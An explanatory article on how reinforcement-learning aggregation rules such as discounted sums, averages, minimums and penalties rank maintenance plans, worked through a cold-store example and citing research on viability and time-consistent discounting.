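# Adding up state rewards over time in maintenance tasks: discounted sums, averages, minimums and chance constraints

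## Keeping a condition true, and the choice of how to add up the score

In a maintenance task, an agent has to keep a *maintained condition* true for as long as the task lasts, such as a cold store staying within its temperature range, a battery staying above a minimum charge, or a pump running. The usual way to specify such a task to a machine comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical feedback. At every time step, the agent receives a score for the state it is in. Comparing different ways of running the cold store requires an *aggregation rule*, which turns the endless stream of scores into one number or one requirement. Several such rules are in use, and they lead to different judgments, for instance about whether a week of warm storage now is acceptable in exchange for years of cold storage afterwards.

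### Keeping and reaching

*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) notes that most research on automated planning has dealt with goals that an agent reaches once. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, call these achievement goals: the agent adopts one, brings the state about and drops it. A maintenance goal stays in force. Their example is a Mars rover, which can finish an experiment and move on, but always needs enough charge to drive back to base from wherever it is. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the same distinction between "transient" and "invariant" goals. Charging a battery to 80% is a transient goal, while staying within a resource limit is an invariant one, which the agent never completes.

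Keeping a condition true also presupposes that it would otherwise stop being true, whether through decay, bad weather or another person's actions. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argues in *The Logic of Action*, a chapter from the Gifford Archives, that an agent can destroy a state that would persist without help, but cannot preserve it.

In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, a goal to reach has the form "eventually q" and a goal to maintain has the form "always q". Taken literally, "always q" is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard account of safety properties, in which some "bad thing" must never happen. If it does happen, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo the failure. A cold store that must always stay within its temperature range therefore fails permanently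 if it is too warm for a single hour.

Baral, Eiter and colleagues, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, think this is the wrong reading of "maintain", because maintaining something implies repairing it when it deteriorates. A weaker formula is "always, eventually q", which means that the condition returns after any lapse. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this is a liveness property, which no finite record can refute. A cold store could be warm for ten years and still satisfy the formula, provided it was cold at some time in the eleventh and again after every later lapse. That seems far too lax for a cold store, but Baral and colleagues find the formula too strong in other cases. Their example is a customer service inbox that is never empty because messages arrive faster than a diligent agent can handle them. They instead propose k-maintainability, which requires that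 the agent can restore the condition within k steps whenever the environment doesn't interfere for that long.

Agent designers make a related distinction. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) separates reactive maintenance goals, where the agent restores the condition after a lapse, from proactive ones, where it avoids situations that would lead to a lapse. All of these are yes-or-no tests on a whole run. A numerical score can instead allow good periods elsewhere in the run to make up for a lapse.

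### States, policies and two kinds of failure

The standard model behind the numerical approach is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. Maintenance tasks need only a *state reward*, which is the score for the state at a given step. A *violation* is a step at which the maintained condition does not hold.

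Some violations are reversible. If a cold store warms up because someone left the door open, shutting the door lets it cool again. An *absorbing failure* is one from which no action leads back, such as the breakdown of a compressor that nobody can replace. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study absorbing failure in *Safe Value Functions* and point out that an agent can't prevent it just by staying out of the failure states one step at a time. For example, a car approaching a wall too fast to stop will crash, even though it hasn't yet. The agent has to keep the system in the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. It can do this indefinitely, but once the system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time whatever the agent does.

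That definition applies when outcomes are not random. When they are, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires a policy that avoids failure with probability one, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires one that works against every disturbance an adversary could choose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the policy preserve viability with probability 1 − δ, for a small δ, over a horizon of T steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the horizon matters. It starts with the states that are safe now, then keeps those from which a policy can stay safe for one more step, then two, and so on. These nested sets shrink towards the kernel, so a state can pass the test for a modest horizon even if no policy can stay safe from there forever.

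### Why the reward alone does not settle the objective

*Planning with General Objective Functions*, a 2020 NeurIPS paper by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, uses a self-driving car to show how the same rewards can serve different objectives. The car gets a reward of −1 at each step with a crash and 0 at every other step. A designer can score a trip by the sum of these rewards or by the lowest one. The sum is −1 for a trip with one crash and −3 for a trip with three, while the minimum is −1 for both.

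In that example, the two designers agree that a trip without a crash is best. Once the rewards have more than two levels, they can rank trips in opposite orders. Suppose a scraped kerb has a reward of −0.4, and compare a trip with five scrapes to a trip with one crash. The trip with the crash has the higher total (−1 against −2), but the trip with the scrapes has the higher minimum (−0.4 against −1). Wang and colleagues add that switching from the sum to the minimum forces the agent to look at the full history of rewards, since an earlier crash caps the score of the whole trip.

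In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on learning agents, keeping the reward function fixed and changing only the rule for combining rewards. In a simulated lunar lander, agents that maximised a discounted sum learned a smooth, fuel-saving descent. Those that maximised the single best reward fired the engines hard and risked crashing, while those that maximised the worst reward descended cautiously. Agents that maximised the sum minus the variance of the rewards stayed in the air until the mission ended, apparently because any landing, good or bad, brings an extreme reward. The experiment shows that the choice of rule can completely change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't rank the rules for maintenance tasks, because landing is a goal to reach rather than a condition to maintain.

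Planning under any of these rules would be hopeless if the agent had to list every possible future. The usual way out is the *Bellman equation*, which for the discounted sum reads

v(s) = r(s) + γ · v(s′).

Under a discounted sum, the value of a state s is its current reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the next state is random, we use its expected value. Tang and colleagues show that many other rules for combining rewards have a recursive equation of the same form. For the minimum, the value is the smaller of the current reward and the value of the next state. A mean requires keeping both a running total and a count. Randomness makes this harder because the expected minimum of the rewards in a run generally differs from the minimum of their expected values.

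However clever the reward function, a designer must also specify how to add up rewards, because that choice depends on the designer's preferences about time. The *reward hypothesis*, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. Four of their five axioms are the classical ones for expected utility. The fifth requires that when the same event is put in front of two possible futures, the gap in value between them is multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that depends only on that event. If the factor is always 1, delay does not reduce value, and the objective is a total or an average. If it is a constant below 1, the objective is a discounted sum. The minimum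 violates this axiom. Putting one bad day in front of two good futures of unequal quality can erase the difference between their minimums, while putting it in front of two futures that each contain a worse day leaves the difference unchanged.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define the environment separately from the objective. The environment consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting distribution, while the reward and discount factor are part of the objective. They compared 17 ways to specify an objective. They proved that several of these, including long-run average reward and temporal logic, can each express a task that the others in that group cannot, so changing the reward will not always make up for choosing the wrong rule for adding up rewards.

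### A cold store with three maintenance plans

The example used throughout is a cold store with a worn cooling unit. The state reward is 0 on a day when the temperature is in range, and otherwise minus the number of degrees by which it is out of range. Days are numbered from 0, and the store has no closing date. The manager can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Days out of range | Degrees out on those days |
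|---|---|---|
| Run worn | 9, 19, 29 and every tenth day after that, for ever | 1 |
| Overhaul now | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Run to ruin | 100 and every day after that | 10 |

Under "Run worn", the unit keeps running and the store slips out of range by one degree every tenth day. "Overhaul now" means switching the unit off for five days of repairs, after which the store is always in range. "Run to ruin" means driving the unit without repairs, which keeps the store in range through day 99, after which the unit fails. This failure is absorbing because no action can restore the unit, whereas the lapses under the other two plans are reversible.

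If failure means permanent ruin, the store starts inside the viability kernel, because "Run worn" and "Overhaul now" both avoid ruin forever. It starts outside if any day out of range counts as failure, because every plan eventually has such a day. A manager who looked only 100 days ahead would miss this, since "Run to ruin" keeps the store in range for exactly that long. Under that plan, the store also leaves the kernel for permanent ruin some time before day 100, on the day the unit becomes too worn for an overhaul to save it, although the thermometer still reads normal then.

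A plain total, the obvious rule, cannot rank "Run worn" against "Run to ruin", because both add up to minus infinity. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, this difficulty led to two of the standard rules being used instead: Ronald Howard adopted the average reward per step in 1960, and David Blackwell adopted the discounted total in 1962.

### Investing and deferring

Two trade-offs recur in maintenance tasks. An agent is *investing* when it accepts a violation now in order to comply later, and *deferring* when it complies now but causes a violation later. Compared with "Run worn", "Overhaul now" is an investment because it violates the condition for five days at the start but ends the lapse every tenth day. "Run to ruin" is a deferral because it complies for the first 100 days, after which the unit no longer works.

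Testing a rule for each trade separately is useful because an owner may want to permit one and forbid the other. Most owners would welcome an agent that shuts the unit down for a timely repair, but would be alarmed by one that keeps a perfect log until the machine can't be repaired. If the unit holds vaccines, even the repair may be unacceptable until someone has moved them.

Scoring rules differ in whether the timing of a violation matters. Wang and colleagues call a rule symmetric if shuffling the rewards of a finite run leaves its score unchanged. The plain sum and the minimum are both symmetric, so moving a violation from the first day to the last doesn't change the score. Under these rules, a trade can improve the score only by changing the number of violations or how bad they get. Discounting isn't symmetric, so postponing a violation can change the score even if nothing else changes.

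The four rules are these:

- The *discounted sum* is the total of all state rewards, with the weight of each reward shrinking by the factor γ for every step of delay.
- The *long-run average* is the limit of the mean reward per step as the run grows without end.
- The *minimum over time* is the reward at the worst single step of the run.
- A *chance constraint* is a requirement, not a score: the probability of violation must stay below a set limit, either at each step taken separately or over the run as a whole.

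## Discounted sums: how the date of a violation sets its price

For a run with state rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. If outcomes are random, the agent maximises the expected value of the discounted sum. Every reward in the cold store is zero or negative, so it is easier to work with the *discounted cost*, which is the same sum with the sign reversed. One degree out of range adds 1 to the discounted cost if it happens today, and γᵗ if it happens on day t.

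The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99 and daily steps, it is 100 days. The days from 100 onwards still hold about 37% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for how far ahead a planner needs to look. Ignoring everything from step τ onwards changes the total by at most γ^τ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. In the cold store, where the worst day is ten degrees out, a manager with γ = 0.99 who ignores everything from day 688 onwards misjudges a plan by less than one degree-day, discounted to the present.

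*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes discounting as a softened deadline. With a hard deadline, the best action depends on the date as well as the state, and a manager who knows the closing date has less reason to make repairs as it approaches. Under a discounted sum, the future looks equally long from every day, so some optimal policy depends only on the present state, which suits upkeep with no end date.

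How quickly γ discounts future rewards depends on the length of a step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats γ as part of the objective, separate from the physical sampling interval. A designer who switches the cold store from daily to hourly control therefore has to change γ from 0.99 to about 0.9996 to keep the same objective. Leaving it at 0.99 would shrink the effective horizon from 100 days to 100 hours.

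### Violating now to comply later

Suppose that an unrepaired machine costs c at every step, forever, and that a repair costs v at each of the next k steps and nothing after that. Without the repair, the discounted cost is c/(1 − γ). With it, the cost is v(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which equals v(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Cancelling the common factor shows that the repair pays when

v(1 − γᵏ) < c.

If v is smaller than c, repairing is always better. Usually v is larger, and the choice depends on γ. When γ is near 0, the left side is close to v, so the agent compares today's penalty for repairing with today's penalty for not repairing and leaves the machine alone. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches 0, so a sufficiently patient agent will accept any repair of finite length and penalty that ends a permanent violation.

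Since 1 − γᵏ is never more than k(1 − γ), the repair is certainly the better choice if its undiscounted total, vk, is less than c times the effective horizon. "Overhaul now" has a total of 15 degree-days, and "Run worn" loses a tenth of a degree per day on average, so an effective horizon above roughly 150 days should favour the overhaul. The actual threshold is about 152 days, because each lapse under "Run worn" comes on the last day of its ten-day stretch and so is discounted slightly more than a steady daily loss would be.

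The length of the repair matters as much as its severity. At γ = 0.99, "Run worn" has a discounted penalty of 9.55. A three-day overhaul at three degrees out of range would have a penalty of 8.91 and be worth doing, but a four-day one would have a penalty of 11.82 and would not.

### Complying now to violate later

For deferring, compare a violation of size x today with one of size gx in k steps' time. The first costs x and the second costs γᵏgx, so postponing pays when

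g < γ⁻ᵏ.

The agent gains by delaying a violation, even one that grows in the meantime, as long as it grows by less than this factor. For a delay of 100 days, the factor is 1.65 at γ = 0.995, 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and 169 at γ = 0.95. The factor grows exponentially with the delay, doubling every 69 days at γ = 0.99. At that rate, being 39 degrees out of range in a year's time reduces the agent's return slightly less than being one degree out today.

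The same arithmetic applies to an absorbing failure. If the failure occurs at step T and incurs a penalty of M at every step from then on, the total discounted penalty is γᵀM/(1 − γ), which is finite. At γ = 0.95, the penalty for "Run to ruin" is 200 when measured on the day the unit fails, but only 1.18 when discounted to day 0, slightly more than the penalty for a single one-degree lapse today.

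Even a permanent violation lowers a discounted sum by only a finite amount, so a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh it. Any failure, if delayed long enough, lowers the sum by less than the smallest lapse today, and a larger penalty for failure only lengthens the delay needed. An owner who thinks that some violations are unacceptable whatever the agent gets in return can't express this with γ alone.

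### The cold store at three discount factors

"Run worn" has lapses on days 9, 19, 29 and so on, so its discounted penalty is γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). The discounted penalty is 3(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) for "Overhaul now" and 10γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ) for "Run to ruin". The manager chooses the plan with the lowest penalty.

| γ | Effective horizon | Run worn | Overhaul now | Run to ruin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 days | 1.57 | 13.57 | 1.18 | Run to ruin |
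| 0.99 | 100 days | 9.55 | 14.70 | 366 | Run worn |
| 0.995 | 200 days | 19.55 | 14.85 | 1,212 | Overhaul now |

The choice changes from "Run to ruin" to "Run worn" near γ = 0.953, an effective horizon of about 21 days, and then to "Overhaul now" near γ = 0.9934. The cost of the overhaul barely changes with γ because all of it falls in the first five days. The cost of ruin falls entirely after day 100, where the weights are most sensitive to γ, so it rises about a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom.

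Each of the three plans is optimal for some reasonable-looking discount factor, even though the store and the rewards stay the same. A designer who picks 0.99 because it is familiar has chosen, probably without noticing, a plan that lets the store go out of range every tenth day forever.

A discounting manager might also ask to drive the unit hard and overhaul it at the last possible moment, a plan that isn't on the list. If day 48 were the last day on which an overhaul could save the unit, the late overhaul would cost 1.16 in today's terms at γ = 0.95, less than the 1.18 for ruin. If the last day were day 47 or earlier, ruin would be cheaper, so whether the manager would choose to save the unit depends on how long the overhaul can wait.

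### Reading γ as a chance of survival

The best-known interpretation of γ is the probability that the process continues for another step. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, suppose that a process ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever state it is in, and that costs stop when it ends. The process is then still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so minimising the expected undiscounted total cost over this random lifetime is the same as minimising the expected discounted sum. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, notes that the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so under this interpretation the effective horizon is its expected lifetime.

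An engineer can then estimate γ instead of guessing it. Reinhardt and colleagues take a process with hourly steps that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 hours. Solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 56 years. With daily steps, the same assumption gives a γ of about 0.99995. The cold store's costs are then roughly 2,050 for "Run worn", 15 for "Overhaul now" and 204,000 for "Run to ruin", which makes either alternative more than a hundred times as costly as the overhaul.

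The usual discount factors are strange choices for upkeep when read as survival probabilities. A manager with γ = 0.99 per day acts as if the store has a 2.6% chance of still being open in a year. At γ = 0.95, the chance of lasting even 100 days is 0.6%, which is why ruin on day 100 barely lowers the discounted sum.

Reading γ as an interest rate leads to the same conclusion. Dewanto and Gallagher give the rate per step as (1 − γ)/γ, so with daily steps, γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 1% a day, at which a debt grows 39-fold in a year. An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a daily γ of about 0.99987 and an effective horizon of about 20 years. This reading makes sense if a violation causes a financial loss, such as spoiled stock, but it gives no obvious reason to care less about a patient who needs a vaccine next year than about one who needs it now.

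The survival reading partly justifies discounting for upkeep with no end date. A store with no planned closing date will probably close someday, and the maintained condition won't matter after that. But the reading covers only endings that don't depend on the agent's conduct. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions, as the most important ending in maintenance often does. A worn compressor fails because of how the manager ran it. Its failure also starts the costs, whereas in the model of Reinhardt and colleagues failure stops them. If the manager includes the risk of breakdown in 1 − γ, the calculation treats temperature as if it stopped mattering after the breakdown. Only events that end the need for cold storage, such as the sale or demolition of the building, belong in γ.

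One response is to let the chance of continuing depend on what the agent does. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply both the current reward and γ by a continuation probability that falls when a violation occurs. The effect depends on the sign of the rewards. Their rewards are never negative, so a shorter future is a loss. The cold store's rewards are never positive, so a violation would benefit the agent by reducing its future penalties. Adding a positive constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies under a fixed γ, but here it adds an incentive to survive.

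Even with positive rewards, this rule can favour the wrong plan for the cold store. Suppose each day is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and each degree out of range cuts the chance of continuing by about 10%. "Run to ruin" then scores about 64, "Run worn" about 52 and "Overhaul now" about 23. The overhaul scores lowest because its 15 degree-days come first and cut the weight of every later day to 22% of what it was. Ruin scores highest because the store stays in range for the first 100 days. Milosevic and colleagues designed their method for a different problem, keeping a simulated walker's speed, forces and joint torques within local limits, and they say that the right objective depends on the application.

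There is also the problem that nobody knows the hazard exactly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result by Peter Sozou. A known, constant hazard gives the geometric weights γᵗ. If the agent is unsure of the hazard, it has to average the survival curves for all the hazards it considers possible. For an exponential distribution of hazards with mean κ, the average is

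1/(1 + κt).

This curve has a much longer tail. The chance of lasting 1,000 days is about 1 in 22,000 if the hazard is known to be 1% a day, but 1 in 11 if the hazard is uncertain and averages 1% a day, because the store's actual hazard may be far lower. A manager who doesn't know the hazard should therefore give the distant future far more weight than a single γ does.

### Keeping to a plan

Weighting rewards by 1/(1 + κt) is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and it is a common model of how people and animals value delayed rewards. An agent that discounts this way and resets t to zero each day may abandon its plans even though it has learned nothing new.

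Geometric weights avoid this. If two plans are identical until day n, the difference in their costs measured from day 0 is γⁿ times the difference measured from day n. Multiplying by a positive number can't change which plan has the lower cost, so the agent ranks them the same way on both days. The manager who planned at γ = 0.95 to overhaul the unit on day 48 will still want to when the day comes, because the overhaul then costs 13.57, while letting the unit fail 52 days later costs 13.89.

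The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any moment. He proved that, when discount weights depend only on the distance from the present, the person sticks to the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant proportional rate. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved the corresponding result for agents that act in discrete steps.

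*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) retells a story by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that could easily be about maintenance. In February, most people would rather do a painful seven-hour task on April 1 than an eight-hour one on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they want to put it off. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.02 per day reproduce this reversal. Sixty days before April 1, the discounted length of the earlier task is 3.18 hours and that of the later one is 3.23, so the agent plans to do the earlier one. On April 1 the discounted lengths are 7 and 6.25 hours, so the agent postpones. An agent that discounts geometrically may prefer either date, depending on γ, but its preference is the same in February and April.

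*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which the change of mind wastes money. The rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits. With the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. A step later, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising. A cold-store manager with these preferences would buy the parts for an overhaul and then not carry it out.

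Postponement can even go on forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the next two steps and can either collect a reward or wait one step for a slightly larger one. At every step it plans to wait once and then collect, so it keeps waiting and never receives anything. A geometric agent in the same situation waits for a while and then collects. The first agent fails because its look-ahead window moves along with it. An agent with a fixed closing date plans consistently, even though it also ignores everything after that date. This matters for upkeep because planners often use a rolling window for tasks that have no end.

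Strotz described two options for people who know they will change their minds. They can bind themselves in advance, for instance by arranging a penalty for backing out, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. A manager could make a binding commitment by signing a repair contract with a cancellation fee.

The argument from an unknown hazard still holds, because a manager who learns from experience stays on the original hyperbolic curve instead of restarting it each day. If the store is still open on day n, the chance that it will be open on a later day t is (1 + κn)/(1 + κt), which is the original weight multiplied by a constant. Under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which covers agents whose discounting changes with age, that constant multiple makes the manager consistent. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise find that an unknown hazard can't explain the postponed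 task, because the longer the task fails to go away by itself, the lower the hazard seems and the less reason there is to wait. Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive, not whether it will.

Another drawback of hyperbolic weights is that, like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, they add up to infinity when maintenance never ends. "Run worn" and "Run to ruin" therefore both have infinite totals, as they did under the plain sum. Lattimore and Hutter mention that raising 1 + κt to a power slightly above 1 fixes this.

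Consistency does not guarantee a good choice. On day 0, an agent with γ = 0.95 that has only the three original plans will choose ruin and follow that plan to the end.

### The defence of discounting and the reply

Much of the case for discounting is mathematical. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, every run has a finite total, so the agent can compare any two plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the Bellman update, which recalculates the value of each state from its successors, becomes a contraction. Each round of updating shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so the estimates converge to a single answer from any starting point. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the theory holds whatever the pattern of states a policy keeps returning to, whereas methods for the long-run average need to know or assume something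 about that pattern. They also note that a lower γ reduces the noise in estimates from sampled runs but adds some bias.

These are good reasons for a programmer to like discounting, but they have nothing to do with how much a violation on day 100 matters. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when it belongs to the solution method and not to the problem, and they argue that such factors are "sensitive and troublesome". In their experiment with a grid-navigation task, agents with a higher γ learned more slowly, while those with a γ below a critical value settled on worse policies. That value was about 0.83, but it changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even between versions of the same task. It is hard to find even when the designer knows the environment completely. For the cold store the critical value is about 0.9934, which is easy to calculate only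 because there are three plans and nothing is random.

The convenience also fades at the high values of γ that upkeep needs. To guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its initial size, the Bellman update needs 90 rounds at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99. It needs about 94,000 when γ is about 0.99995, the daily value that follows from a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. A designer who lowers γ to speed up learning also changes the objective. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run the resulting suboptimal policy forever.

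In robotics, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that an arbitrary discount factor usually has little meaning in engineering, and they derive conditions under which it prevents an agent from reaching its goal. They prefer to minimise a true cost, such as time or energy, and end the run when the agent reaches the goal, which keeps the total finite without discounting. This solution doesn't work for maintenance tasks because they have no goal at which to stop.

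The more serious defence is that the future is uncertain. The store may close, and a forecast for day 1,000 is less reliable than one for tomorrow. But the probabilities in the model already account for this uncertainty in the expected value. Lattimore and Hutter report the view that explicit discounting is therefore unnecessary, because the environment can represent both the risks of delay and any preference for early rewards. On that view, a manager who thinks the store has a 30% chance of closing within 20 years should put this into the model. If the risk of closure is constant, the result is still a discounted sum, but its γ comes from a forecast and is far closer to 1 than the values at which ruin or permanent lapses look best.

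For some systems, even a forecast doesn't help much. Van Roy gives the example of an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions per second and has to perform well for a very long time. Its discount factor should be extremely close to 1, but there is no reason to pick one particular value, so he suggests taking the limit as γ approaches 1, which gives the long-run average.

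## When a penalty is large enough to rule out violations

A designer who has to keep the discount factor well below 1 can still change the rewards, most simply by penalizing the agent for an absorbing failure. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty makes a discounting agent behave as if failure were forbidden, provided there is an upper limit on how long the system can take to fail after leaving the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Many machines have such a limit. Without one, failure could come so long after the system leaves the kernel that discounting would shrink any fixed penalty to almost nothing.

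### The theorem and its threshold

The system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and rewards are bounded. Once the system leaves the kernel, it fails within T steps (T_f in the paper) whatever the agent does. When it fails, the agent receives a penalty p once and the run ends. The theorem compares this penalised task with a constrained one, in which the agent maximises the original discounted sum using only policies that never fail. For every p above some finite threshold p*, all optimal policies for the penalised task are safe from every state in the kernel and are also optimal for the constrained task.

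The proof replaces any policy that leaves the kernel with one that copies it until the last step inside and then switches to a safe course. Both policies collect the same rewards up to the switch. After that, the original incurs the penalty p within T steps and the replacement never does, so the replacement scores higher if p is large enough. This holds no matter when the original leaves the kernel, because geometric discounting ranks the two continuations the same way at any date. In theory, a penalty above the threshold does no harm, since a safe policy never incurs it.

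In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ.

R is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, so the first term is the most an agent can collect on its way to failure. R_out is the highest reward for a step that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that does. Their difference is the most the agent could gain on the step when it leaves the kernel. V_min, the worst constrained value, is the discounted sum that the best safe policy earns from the least favourable state in the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps late.

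Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and V_min is 0. The threshold is then as follows.

| γ | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 3,540 | 2.8 billion |
| 0.99 | 24 | 177 | 3,860 |
| 0.99995 | 22 | 102 | 370 |

The bottom row uses the daily discount factor for a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, and the penalty there is barely larger than the number of days on which a doomed system can still earn rewards. In the top row the penalty is far larger, because the same exponential discounting that made deferring attractive also makes the required penalty grow exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.95, it doubles for every 13.5 steps. The theorem's guarantee of a finite penalty can therefore be of very little practical use for short-sighted agents, especially when wear is slow and a machine may run for months after it has passed the point of repair.

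### What the threshold means for the cold store

On the last day an overhaul can save the cooling unit, a manager with γ = 0.95 compares 13.57 for the overhaul with the penalty for ruin, discounted over the days left until the breakdown. If the breakdown is 52 days away, the penalty must exceed 195 to make the overhaul the better choice, so the existing penalty of 200 is just enough. The penalty would have to be 295 at 60 days and about 2,290 at 100 days.

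A large enough penalty rules out only ruin, so with day 48 as the last chance for repairs, the manager would still choose the late overhaul over "Run worn". This is safe in a deterministic world, but misjudging the last day by one would be enough to lose a real compressor.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a similar bound for a penalty C that the agent pays at every step after failing. An unsafe action earns at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C from then on. A safe one earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

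C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

A penalty of C at every step forever has the same discounted total as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the first step. For rewards between 0 and 1, the single penalty is 36 at γ = 0.95 and H = 20, 3,360 at γ = 0.95 and H = 100, and 173 at γ = 0.99 and H = 100. These values are close to those from the other formula.

Both bounds are sufficient but can be far larger than a task needs. In the cold store, the rewards before ruin range from −3 to 0. With the breakdown 52 days away, the bound of Thomas and colleagues is therefore 43 degrees a day, though ten is enough. The bound treats the overhaul as if it lasted forever.

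They tested their method on simulated robots that must not fall over or, in one case, touch the ground with the head. With γ = 0.99 and a look-ahead of ten steps, the robots earned similar or better rewards than several methods that learn without a model of the system, and had far fewer violations. Because falls happen quickly, the necessary penalty is small. A lump sum of about 11 would be enough for rewards between 0 and 1.

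A longer horizon does not always lower the penalty needed to rule out violations. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot at the edge of a shelf that loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units away. If it drives off the edge, it falls for one unit of time and gains 1 on the way down. With an effective horizon of a tenth of a unit, the penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed about 4,400. This threshold drops to about 4.2 at a horizon of one and a half units, then rises towards 6 as the horizon grows and the total includes nearly all of the 5 lost by crossing the shelf and the 1 gained by falling. Long repairs have the same effect in maintenance because they reduce the total reward from the safe course.

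The threshold also depends on which states are rewarded. In a satellite simulation with γ = 0.6, any penalty above zero was enough when only the target orbit was rewarded. When the satellite was rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because some satellites at the right altitude were already bound to crash or drift out of range. Rewarding a normal thermometer reading in the cold store has the same defect, because the thermometer reads normal for weeks after the unit can no longer be saved.

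When one doomed state leads to another, they advise penalising the earlier one. If an inspector can tell when the unit has passed the point of repair, a fine of about 14 on that day would make the manager overhaul it in time.

### Lapses that the agent can undo

When failure is not absorbing, the agent can keep collecting rewards after the penalty. Massiani and colleagues note that the theorem still holds with a higher threshold, because discounting limits the total of those later rewards, but they leave the derivation to the reader. If rewards are at most R everywhere, the threshold rises by at most Rγ/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, it rises from 40 to at most 59 at γ = 0.95 and T = 20, and from 177 to at most 276 at γ = 0.99 and T = 100.

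This does not help if the system starts outside the kernel, as the cold store does when any warm day counts as failure. A fine on each warm day then only counts them, with discounting. At γ = 0.95, the discounted number of warm days is 0.12 for "Run to ruin", 1.57 for "Run worn" and 4.52 for "Overhaul now". The fine multiplies all three figures equally, so the manager chooses ruin whether the fine is one or a million. (If the original penalty per degree stays in place, it also favours ruin at this γ.)

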